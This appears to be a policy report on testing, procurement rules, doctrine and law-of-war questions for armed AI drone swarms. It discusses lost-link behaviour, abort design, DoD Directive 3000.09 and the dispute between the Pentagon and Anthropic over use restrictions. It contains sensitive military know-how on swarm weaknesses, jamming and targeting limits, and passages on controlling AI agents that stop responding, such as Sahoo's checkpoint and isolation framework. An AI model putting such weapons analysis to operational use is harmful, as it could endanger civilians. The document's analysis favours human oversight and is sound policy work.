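The office wants swarms ready for transition to operational units within 90 days. At two missions a day, that allows 180 test missions, but showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 missions without a failure. Non-deterministic behaviour makes the shortage of tests worse, because a swarm that handles a situation correctly once may handle it differently the next time.

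An army that buys from several vendors can replace one supplier without losing the whole swarm. But a fault can arise between two products that each work as specified. If one company's scout marks a vehicle as a probable tank, and another company's attack drone treats every marked vehicle as approved, the swarm will attack a target that nobody approved. Updates also multiply the cases to test. If four vendors each have three versions of a product in service, there are 81 possible combinations of versions.

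The minimum of four aircraft is low for a project meant to field large numbers of drones. Four drones form six pairs that can interfere with each other or pass on an error, while 25 drones form 300. A good demonstration with four drones justifies testing larger groups, but it does not show that 25 would behave the same way.

### What the June 2026 event produced

The test event, Crucible 2, was due to take place at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June. According to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026), CDAO received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies, including Anduril, Auterion, Palantir and Scout AI. Some were to demonstrate their technology and others only to observe, but all 25 would get contracts to continue the work. DefenseScoop had earlier reported that the office expected to narrow the field after the event. Both reports can be true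 if all 25 companies get a small first contract and fewer get a larger one later. But if a company can get a contract by only observing, the event does little to screen companies before that first contract.

Public evidence about the results is scarce. Lockheed Martin (2026), one of the 25 companies, wrote in September that it had demonstrated at the June event that its swarm software could deliver offensive and defensive capabilities. It did not report the number of drones, missions or failures, or describe what the operator did.

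The same announcement gives more detail about a separate Army exercise, in which Lockheed Martin's drones formed a wall in front of an opposing swarm. The company says the wall held even though two drones temporarily lost their connection. The drones adjusted the wall with little human input, but could lock on to individual attackers only after the operator switched them to another mode. A buyer could write this division of control into a contract, since testers can check whether any drone locks on before the switch. The company doesn't report whether anyone tried to make a drone lock on early.

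### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American policy that an armed swarm has to satisfy. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the department updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive covers design, purchase and testing as well as use, so a buyer can't leave compliance to the commander.

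The directive bans no particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, called the update "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The standard is still "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the phrase has no agreed definition and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague.

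The 2023 text is more exact about procedure than about the standard. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

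Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that, under an operator's supervision, defend crewed bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against attacking equipment such as missiles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

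A company therefore has a strong reason to describe its swarm as semi-autonomous. The definition covers weapons that attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

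At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres before the drones have taken off. Other vehicles will probably be in that area too. A buyer could address this by defining a target group with numbers, for instance up to 12 tanks within 3 km of where an operator saw them and no more than 30 minutes after the sighting. Outside those limits, the drones would need a new approval.

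The directive also requires new tests when a weapon changes after its operational testing, to confirm that its safety features still work. This requirement is hard to combine with learning in the field, because nobody can retest a swarm between attacks. An army could let a swarm learn better routes in flight but require testers to examine any change to its target types or thresholds before the change takes effect.

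The definitions concern weapon systems, but a language-model agent that plans a mission and assigns targets may run on a computer far from any weapon. Just Security argues that autonomy may come to lie in the network that connects weapons, not in any one of them. If a language model chose all the targets and each drone attacked only the target it received, a company could call each drone semi-autonomous by counting the model as the operator. The contract should therefore require the operator to be a person.

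On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum calls for deliberate adoption of AI that respects the chain of command (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that systems should be reliable, steerable and controllable (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). A revision could therefore tighten or loosen the rules for swarms.

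The Pentagon's statements differ on how much autonomy military AI should have. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI did not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement may be accurate about weapons now in service, but the Swarm Forge call invites companies to demonstrate systems that would not fit it.

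### British and NATO standards

Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, the directive sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", while wider British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. The directive covers an AI system's whole life and makes named senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for whether its AI meets the department's ethical principles, so a buyer can tell whose approval a system still needs.

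NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They also call for people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is much easier to test than the first two.

The American, British and NATO standards sound alike but could lead to different conclusions about the same swarm. Suppose an operator studies a depot, approves 20 vehicles as targets and launches the drones, which then lose contact for the last ten minutes of the flight. The operator has exercised judgement, so the American standard may be satisfied. A British official could reasonably object, because "oversight" suggests that somebody is still watching. NATO's principles call for clear responsibility and a way to deactivate the drones, and the second is missing once contact is lost. All three standards leave room for argument, so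 allies who buy a swarm together would do better to agree on how long it may operate without contact than on the wording of a standard.

### Whether a supplier may restrict use

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over a different kind of contract term, one that lets the supplier limit how the buyer uses its product. The Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Toh and Ayoub trace the standoff to reports that American forces had used Claude in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

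Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed to use Claude for any purpose it considered lawful. He then moved to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status intended for suppliers that a hostile state might use to sabotage national security systems. Trump also tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic sued, according to AP.

Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights, so it seems wrong for a supplier to decide which lawful operations may go ahead. Commanders also need to know that a tool won't stop working during an operation. But suppliers have a case for setting limits too, because they know more than their customers about how their models fail. The government can also rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, as Trump's memorandum showed, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a signed contract.

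A restriction on use is a weak form of control over a swarm. The supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network, so it can't tell whether the army is keeping to the terms. If the supplier trains the model to refuse prohibited uses, a refusal in flight could leave 25 drones without instructions. In the Pentagon's orchestrator contest, OpenAI limits its contribution to functions such as voice control. This limit is easier to check because it applies to what the product does.

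"Any lawful use" also doesn't cover whether the product works. It permits the army to use a model for choosing targets even if the model is bad at telling a bus from a tank. A contract could permit every lawful use and still require the supplier to list the conditions in which it has tested the model and the failures it knows about, so that a commander who went beyond those conditions would be doing so knowingly.

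### Dividing the duties

Developers know their software best but also profit from selling it. They should have to disclose test results and known failures, and report every change. Buyers have to check those claims with their own staff and data. A commander decides where and when to use the swarm, and needs the authority to refuse a mission outside the tested conditions. Regulators, including independent test offices and legal reviewers, have to be able to stop a purchase without answering to the officials who want it delivered.

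In the United States these duties are becoming more concentrated. Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). One accountable manager could end arguments between offices over who should fix a fault. But neither the manager nor the command replaces an independent tester, and the Pentagon has cut its main testing office by about half. Toh and Ayoub add that industry leaders are taking a larger role in policy on how technology is bought, tested and overseen, including technology in which they have a financial stake.

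Buying aircraft and software separately gives the buyer back some power. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force awarded Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone wingmen, which will fly alongside crewed fighters, while six other companies compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The Air Force could reject software that ignores corrections and keep the aircraft. It would still need to name one organisation responsible for the combined system, or each company could blame the other after an accident.

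### The case against heavy requirements

A requirement that delays a weapon can also lead to deaths if soldiers are already facing enemy swarms while their own side is still testing. Under the old system, the F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s until 2011 to go from concept to first delivery. A radio that can resist this year's jamming may be useless after a fraction of that time. Hegseth wrote in July 2025 that "drone dominance is a process race as much as a technological race" and that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hinder lethality, as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon taps 25 firms for small, cheap attack drone competition* (2026).

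Delay does particular harm in defence because troops waiting for a weapon against drones have less protection in the meantime. In November 2026 Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Rules can also hinder testing. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose U.S. National Drone Association helped run the January demonstration at Camp Blanding, told DefenseScoop that "restrictions and red tape" prevented such tests at many American bases.

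The Pentagon's alternative is to buy through frequent competitions. In its Drone Dominance Program, troops fly rival attack drones and the department orders from the winners. It originally planned to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first phase, rising to 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last. After the second contest, it planned to buy about 60,000 from the top performers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). These contests are a sensible way to test whether a drone flies well and hits what its pilot aims at.

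A contest is a poor way to find a fault that appears once in 300 missions. It may also miss the risks of linking drones into a swarm later. Auterion, which makes the Nemyx swarm software, competed in the first contest. If an army later used such software to link thousands of cheap drones bought for individual pilots, it would have a new kind of weapon without buying a new aircraft. The drone contract should therefore require a new test whenever the drones are linked to swarm software.

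Testing also costs less than the complaint about delay suggests. Flying 299 missions with 25 drones each, and losing every drone, would use up 7,475 drones. At $2,300 each, they would cost about $17 million, or 5% of the $345 million price of 150,000 drones. Time is the harder problem, but ten test teams each flying two missions a day could finish in 15 days if they had the ranges and staff. An army in a hurry therefore has more reason to pay for extra testers than to drop the tests.

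Many requirements, such as a log the buyer can read or a strike approval that expires after five minutes, add almost no time to delivery if they are in the specification from the start. The case for fast delivery is strongest for unarmed drones, individually piloted ones and defences against incoming weapons, which the American directive already exempts in part. It is weakest for an armed swarm that chooses its own targets, because any fault would reach every unit that receives it.

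### Requirements for an armed swarm

In the table, "in force" means that an existing policy contains the demand. For the American directive, the label refers to the 2023 text. "Proposed" means that a named researcher or institute has suggested the demand. "Inference" means that the demand follows from the evidence about swarms but isn't in an existing rule or a named proposal. Most of the demands that concern the group as a whole are inferences, because the policies mainly address single weapons.

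| Behaviour demanded | Evidence accepted | Who checks | What triggers a retest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Design documents, training and realistic tests | The armed service, and senior officials if the weapon is autonomous | A new mode of operation | In force (U.S. directive); trigger is inference |
| An attack stays within the commander's intended time and area, or the weapon stops or asks for new input | Realistic tests against an opponent who adapts | Military testers | A change to the weapon after operational testing | In force (U.S. directive) |
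| People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Trials with a working link and a broken one | Each NATO member | New radios or a larger swarm | Demand in force as a NATO principle; the rest is inference |
| Error rates and confidence thresholds stay within published limits | Documented results from an agreed test protocol | The buyer's own testers | New recognition software | Demand and evidence proposed (SIPRI); trigger is inference |
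| Agents interpret orders correctly and carry out corrections | Tests with misleading information and late corrections | A panel of operators and a red team | A new language model | Tests proposed (Sahoo); late corrections and trigger are inference |
| Separate software cancels any strike without valid authorisation | Formal proof and live trials | Independent testers | Any change to that software or its connections | Mechanism proposed (Oktenli); the rest is inference |
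| Every armed drone obeys an abort, or ends its attack at a set time if it loses contact | Results for each drone in trials of the whole swarm under jamming | Independent testers | A larger swarm or new coordination rules | Inference |
| Approval for a target group lapses outside a set area, time and number of targets | Trials in which the targets scatter | Military testers and legal reviewers | New target types | Inference |
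| Target types and attack thresholds don't change in flight without a person's approval | Locked settings and attempts by a red team to alter them | Independent testers | Any change to those settings | Inference |
| Approvals and limits stay attached to a task when it passes between vendors' drones | Trials with the exact versions that units will use | One named integrator, then the buyer | An update from any vendor | Inference |
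| The buyer can read and replay the logs without the supplier | A replay by the buyer's staff before final payment | The buyer | A new log format | Inference |

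## Limits and procedures for operating a swarm

A contract can require a manufacturer to build in a boundary or a timer, but the commander has to choose the boundary and the time limit for each mission. Somebody also has to decide in advance who may order an attack, who may cancel it and what the drones do when they lose contact. Armies normally write such decisions into doctrine and train soldiers to follow it.

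No army appears to have published doctrine or training rules for operating an armed swarm, although classified rules may exist. The closest public guidance is a 90-page U.S. Marine Corps handbook on small drones from June 2025. According to Military Times' *The Marines now have an official drone-fighting handbook* (2025), the handbook standardises the names of holding and loitering areas, uses "hot walls" and "pizza slices" to divide airspace quickly, and includes a template for the briefing before a strike. Much of this would suit a swarm, but a swarm also needs rules for how long an approval lasts and whether one drone may pass a target to another.

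In April 2026 the U.S. Army was still finalising its guidance on the tactical use of small drones, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA:n asevoimat ottaa nyt oppia Ukrainasta*. Soldiers were already practising with larger groups, and at an exercise in Lithuania they sometimes massed tens of drones to pin down an opposing force, according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026). A 46-page Army guide from October, described in Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026), lists attack drones among the Army's weapons but concentrates on the operational and strategic levels of war. For now, a commander would have to put procedures together from guidance on individual drones, the American directive and proposals such as Sahoo's.

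### Limits before launch

Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second and is out of contact for ten minutes. It can travel 20 × 600 = 12,000 metres, so it could be anywhere within 12 km of its last known position, an area of π × 12², or about 450 square km. A steady wind of 10 metres a second would move this circle 6 km downwind without enlarging it, so the drone could be up to 18 km away. A swarm of 25 drones starting from one place can reach the same area, but can attack at 25 points within it.

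A commander can set four limits before launch. Suppose they are a box of 3 km by 2 km, a timer that ends permission to attack five minutes after the last contact, a target list that contains only tanks, and a maximum of five attacks for the whole swarm:

| Limit | What the swarm could still attack | What the limit doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything within 12 km, about 450 square km | |
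| Boundary | Anything in 6 square km | An attack on civilians inside the box |
| Timer | Anything within 6 km, about 113 square km | A mistake in the first five minutes |
| Target list | Anything within 12 km that the software takes for a tank | An attack on a lorry that the software misidentifies |
| Maximum number | Any five targets within 12 km | Five attacks on the wrong targets |

The timer halves the distance the drone can cover before it must stop attacking, which reduces the area to a quarter. The boundary reduces the area to a little over 1%.

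Even together, the four limits leave a substantial risk. Suppose the box contains ten tanks and 50 civilian lorries, and the software accepts eight of the tanks and one lorry as targets. If the swarm attacks five of those nine at random, the chance that it attacks the lorry is 5 ÷ 9, or 56%. The limits also allow an attack on a tank whose crew is surrendering, or one that has just stopped beside a school bus. A commander has a legal duty to take precautions to spare civilians, and so would still need to know who is in the box.

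The boundary works only if the drones' position readings are accurate. If an enemy shifts those readings by 600 metres along the length of the box, a fifth of the area in which the drones may attack will lie outside the real boundary. The commander could keep the drones 600 metres inside every edge, but that would leave them only 1.44 of the box's 6 square kilometres.

The timer should start from the last valid message, not when the drone detects that it has lost contact. If detection takes 30 seconds, the later start would let the drone fly another 600 metres with permission to attack.

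A limit on the total number of attacks a swarm may make can fail when jamming splits the swarm. If the limit is five and each half counts only its own attacks, the swarm can make ten. The commander could avoid this by choosing five particular drones before launch and authorizing each to attack once, but if one of them crashes before attacking, the swarm can't use that attack.

A Ukrainian test illustrates that an area limit alone gives little protection. Around 2024, a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar programmed ten quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 km towards the front and then attack whatever they found in a set area, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, which retells a New Scientist report. The drones had no link to an operator. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, whose company supplied the technology, said that piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a lorry. Nobody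 filmed the attacks, so the account depends on Kokhanovskyi, who was not there. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* points out that such an attack risks killing civilians or the army's own troops.

American drones have made mistakes about both area and target type. At the June 2026 Swarm Forge event, some drones proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operating area, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article. An official thought that the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. Human commanders rejected the proposals. Software that enforced the boundary could have blocked these proposals before they reached the commanders, but it wouldn't have helped if the pickups had been parked inside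 the area.

### The last human decision

Two demonstrations in 2026 placed the last human decision at very different points. In one, on a farm in Maryland, Auterion sent five quadcopters with chalk charges against a working Cold War-era British tank. According to InternetUA, the operator zoomed in on video from the lead drone, selected five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, each following its patch, and hit the tank's side one after another.

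A person selected the target and started the attack, so this is level 1 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, even though the drones steered themselves. At 20 metres a second, the drones would cover the final 200 metres in ten seconds. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 14 metres in that time and could still walk into danger after the button press, but the operator's picture of the scene would be only seconds old.

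The other demonstration, at a Swedish test range in January, used a loitering munition, a drone that can search or wait before attacking. BAE Systems Bofors made the drone and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the AI. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. It searched for about 200 seconds and completed the mission in less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

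People set the mission's parameters and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map people had drawn. The last human decision was therefore the button press, up to 320 seconds before the strike, long enough for someone to walk more than 400 metres. Whoever pressed the button had approved an area and a kind of target, and the drone chose the vehicle.

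The test was at level 4 because the pilot could intervene. It would have been at level 5 without a link, but the link stayed up throughout, so the test doesn't show how the drone behaves when contact is lost. It also involved only one drone, and BAE's press release didn't mention the strike. Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the 1990s, although a radar is usually easier to distinguish from civilian objects by its signal than a vehicle is by its outline.

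A person can also influence the choice much earlier, by setting the priorities. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes another system, in which software ranks targets by a weighted score and can switch to a more important one in flight. Suppose the score is a target's importance multiplied by the software's confidence. A command vehicle with an importance of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.72, while a radar vehicle with an importance of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.60. If a closer look raises confidence in the radar vehicle to 0.8, its score rises to 0.80 and the drone switches to it. An operator's approval to attack the command vehicle would then be for the wrong target, so approval should lapse whenever the drone switches.

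The official who described the June event to Bloomberg said people were "on the loop", because drones could find and attack targets autonomously while a commander confirmed the choice. If the drones have to wait for that confirmation, people are "in the loop" in the ordinary sense. Procedures should therefore specify which action the drone can't take until a person presses a button, and how long that permission lasts.

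Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that a commander currently checks every target found by AI, but that the technology could already work without this check. He also says that drones using his company's technology, operating individually, have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Sources told New Scientist that Ukraine's government bans AI in the final stage of an attack. The reported strikes are consistent with the ban if it covers choosing a target but not steering towards one that a person has chosen.

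### Supervision and abort

During the mission, the commander needs to know when the swarm's plans change, without having to watch every drone. For language-model agents, Sahoo proposes regular checkpoints, and extra ones whenever an agent's situation has changed a lot since the last one. Agents would also show the operator their planned sequence of actions and how much of it would be irreversible. The operator could then stop the sequence before it starts, which is much easier than stopping it just before the last step.

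An abort order has to reach every drone in the swarm, because a single armed drone that misses it can still attack. In the earlier example of 25 drones, one transmission reached all of them only 60% of the time, and sending it twice would raise this to 99%. But a drone behind a hill will probably miss both transmissions, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Each drone should acknowledge an abort order, and the operator's display should show "24 of 25 aborted" instead of "abort sent". Drones can relay the order to neighbours that the operator can't reach. Each order needs a digital signature so that a captured drone can't forge one, and a mission number so that an enemy can't record the order and replay it on another day.

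An abort order also has to arrive in time. A Swarmer operator can transmit only once a minute, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.2 km. An abort ordered in the last 200 metres would usually arrive after the explosion. If an operator must be able to stop an attack that late, the swarm needs a channel that allows more frequent transmissions, even though these are easier for the enemy to detect and jam.

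iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together* reports that Auterion's Nemyx has a certified safety layer that lets a commander arm or disarm the whole swarm instantly, and that each drone continues towards its objective if communications fail completely. The commander can't disarm the drones after such a failure, so the safety layer gives no protection when it may matter most.

In a safer design, each drone stays armed only while it keeps receiving permission, rather than until it receives an abort. The operator can cancel the attack by stopping the transmissions, and a drone that loses the signal disarms itself. The disadvantage is that an enemy can also disarm the swarm by jamming it.

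### What a drone does after losing contact

A lost-link rule determines whether jamming stops an attack or only stops the operator from calling it off:

| Rule | Military effect | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | Jamming the operator's link doesn't stop the attack | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |
| Return | Jamming stops the attack, and the drones may lead the enemy to the launch site | Low, apart from crashes with a live warhead |
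| Loiter | The attack can resume if contact returns before the battery runs out | Low at first, but the drone eventually has to land or crash |
| Take only reversible actions | Jamming stops attacks, but some searching can continue | Low if no weapon release counts as reversible |

iHLS and Chip.pl report that Nemyx follows the first rule. Auterion's announcement of the Camp Blanding test doesn't mention a lost-link rule, so the evidence for this behaviour is second-hand. An army that buys the software may also be able to choose another setting.

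RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, says that it isn't technically challenging to make a group of drones reroute or return to the operator when it encounters electronic warfare. But armies want autonomous drones partly because jamming is so common, and if a swarm always returned when jammed, an enemy could stop its attack with just a jammer.

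Sahoo proposes that an agent take only reversible actions after it misses a checkpoint or the operator can't confirm its summary. In Sahoo's scenario, checkpoints are 15 minutes apart, so a drone that lost contact just after one would keep its full permissions for almost 15 minutes under this rule alone. At 20 metres a second, it could by then be anywhere within 18 km, an area of more than 1,000 square km. The falling Control Quality Score might trigger one of the framework's five response levels sooner, but an armed drone should have a separate limit that takes effect as soon as it loses contact.

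American policy already restricts what a drone may do out of contact. The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected if communications failed. It also required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time the commander and operator intended, or else end it or ask for more input. A drone without a link can't ask, so it would have to end the attack when the time ran out. Continuing the task after losing contact can therefore comply with the directive, but only against targets an operator has selected and only for a limited time.

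A timer is a compromise between continuing and returning: a drone that loses its link continues for a set time, then disarms. Suppose a jammer protecting a tank column has a range of 3 km. At 20 metres a second, a drone needs 150 seconds to cross the jammed zone, so a 150-second timer lets it reach a target that an operator has already approved. With a two-minute timer, the drone would disarm 600 metres short of the column. A five-minute timer would double the time in which nobody could call off an attack, and the drone wouldn't need the extra time to cross this jammed zone.

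The commander may not know the jammer's range, and an enemy could place jammers further forward. If the column moves, the drones may also have to search again. At 30 km/h the tanks would travel 1.25 km in 150 seconds, and a drone that has lost sight of its tank could lock on to a different vehicle. When a drone loses sight of its target, Scaleout's software flies it to the target's last known position to look again. If the drone finds several vehicles there, it should treat them as new targets and return.

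The best rule for a drone that loses contact depends on what the operator approved. An unarmed scout can continue its search. A drone with an individually approved target could continue for a short, fixed time. A drone with permission to attack anything of a certain type should lose that permission at once, because nobody has looked at the particular target. An armed drone shouldn't take over a lost neighbour's target, as Nemyx drones reportedly can, unless the operator approved the transfer in advance.

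### Separating faulty drones and resuming the mission

When a commander loses contact with some drones, the swarm is smaller and the condition of those drones is unknown. Sahoo proposes four steps: identify the drones that still respond, isolate those that don't, regroup the responsive ones, and recover or deactivate the isolated ones. The process would start when the share of drones that respond and follow orders falls below a threshold.

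That trigger is too slow for an armed swarm. If the threshold is 0.7, the level at which Sahoo's dashboard sends an alert, seven drones in a swarm of 25 could be unresponsive without setting it off, because 18 ÷ 25 is 0.72. For armed drones, one unexplained failure should be enough to start the process.

Suppose a commander sends a small test order to eight armed drones. Six respond correctly, drone 3 is silent, and drone 7 acknowledges the order but flies the wrong way. The six switch to a new encryption key and stop accepting messages from drones 3 and 7, so neither can send them false reports. But drone 3 may only have lost its signal behind a hill, and without the new key it can no longer receive an abort order through the other drones. The operator therefore needs a separate emergency channel to each drone that stays open after the drone is isolated.

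Sahoo also suggests geofencing, or confining a drone to a set area. A drone that has lost its link can't receive a new boundary, so it can use only one stored before launch. An order to deactivate also needs a working link, and a drone that no longer follows commands may not respond to it. A timer in separate hardware that disarms the warhead would work in both cases, unless the fault has also affected the timer.

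The other six drones must not immediately take over drone 3's target, because drone 3 may still be on its way there. If its permission to attack expires after 150 seconds, they should wait at least that long. They should also avoid anywhere the two isolated drones could be, because neither will coordinate to avoid a collision.

Removing the faulty drones doesn't remove the false information they already sent. If drone 7 falsely reported a missile launcher in a wood, the six remaining drones may still have the launcher on their shared map. Sahoo proposes tracing each belief to its sources and warning every drone which sources are compromised. The six would then rebuild the affected part of the map from other reports.

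Before the mission resumes, the commander should reapprove it for six drones. Six may not have enough battery or munitions for the original task list. They can also tolerate only one further member that sends conflicting messages, whereas eight could tolerate two. If the remaining drones can't search the whole area, the commander has to decide which part to leave out.

Sahoo would recover the isolated drones in order of the risk they pose, so an armed drone near a village would come before an unarmed one over a field. When a drone regains contact, it may have much more data than the link can carry. Tom's Hardware describes a separate Scaleout demonstration for the Swedish Air Force in which a computer in Uppsala stored its detections while its connection was down. After reconnecting, it sent a signal that it was working, then critical alerts, and later routine data. An armed drone should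 first report whether its warhead is live and what it has attacked. When it returns, it needs to land away from people and stay there until somebody has made the warhead safe.

Sahoo's framework would require a review of any incident in which the Control Quality Score fell below 0.6. Investigators would use the logs to reconstruct what happened and determine whether the developer, the purchasing agency or the commander was responsible. An attack drone usually destroys its log when it explodes, so it should send a copy to a nearby drone before its final approach.

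## The law of war, weapons reviews and responsibility

Once investigators know what a swarm did, they must decide whether it was lawful and who should answer for it. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has no special rules for swarms. The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and as customary law they also bind states that never joined the treaty. The duties fall on people, not machines. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) finds that governments accept this but disagree about how far people may rely on software to carry out those duties.

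### Three rules and one hard case

Suppose a commander sends 12 drones against 12 army lorries carrying ammunition. Eight lorries are at a road junction 15 minutes' flight away. The other four are at a farm 6 km further on, which the drones will attack 20 minutes later. The latest picture shows no civilians within 500 metres of any lorry. Five minutes after launch, jamming cuts the link to the operator. A bus with 30 passengers then stops beside one of the lorries at the junction. The drone assigned to that lorry has crashed, so a drone with a larger warhead that was bound for the farm takes over the target.

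**Distinction** means that attacks may be directed only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An attack is also unlawful if it is indiscriminate, for example because nobody directed it at a specific military objective. The lorry is a military objective, so hitting it doesn't break this rule, even with the bus beside it. But if the replacement drone attacks whatever vehicle is nearest to the stored position, it may hit the bus. Lawyers disagree about whether such an honest mistake is a violation. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes a reading in which the ban on attacking civilians covers only deliberate attacks. Even on that reading, recklessness about whether a vehicle is civilian could make the attack indiscriminate.

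Lawyers also disagree about how specific a "specific military objective" must be. If a class of targets is specific enough, a swarm sent to attack 12 army lorries could also attack a thirteenth that arrived after launch. If the commander must have particular objects in mind, the swarm could attack only the original 12, though the drones could still swap those targets among themselves.

An army lorry is military by nature, so a judgement that it is a lawful target stays valid for a long time, but a borrowed civilian lorry is a lawful target only because of how the army is using it, and that use can change during the flight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, observes that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. It warns that looser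 limits on where these weapons are used and what they attack, together with swarms and AI in targeting, could erode the law's existing limits.

**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no ratio, and the test is what the commander expected, not what happened. If he reasonably expected no civilians to be there, the deaths of 30 passengers would not break this rule. But his expectation may not have been reasonable. A bus at 50 km/h travels 12.5 km in 15 minutes, so a picture of the nearest 500 metres is little evidence of who will be at the junction when the drones arrive. An estimate of civilian harm based on the original drone's warhead also doesn't cover the larger warhead.

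**Precautions** are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. In the example, nobody can cancel the attack because the link is down. It is also unclear whether anything has "become apparent" if only a drone's camera has recorded the bus.

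According to Bruun and colleagues, several governments think the duty to cancel requires a person to be involved in real time. Germany argues that people need not control a weapon throughout if they are sufficiently assured of how it will behave, and that a weapon may deactivate itself. On the German view, the swarm in the example would need to recognise the bus and hold its fire, and testers can check whether it does. If it can't, the commander should at least have used a timer that ended permission to attack when contact was lost, provided one was available.

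Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that target selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates over many stages, which is a useful way to think about the duty to check targets. In the example, people narrowed all the vehicles in the area to 12 lorries, and software decided which drone would attack which lorry. The human check still holds if a different drone attacks a lorry, as long as the check also covered that drone's warhead and the surroundings haven't changed, but neither condition is met in the example.

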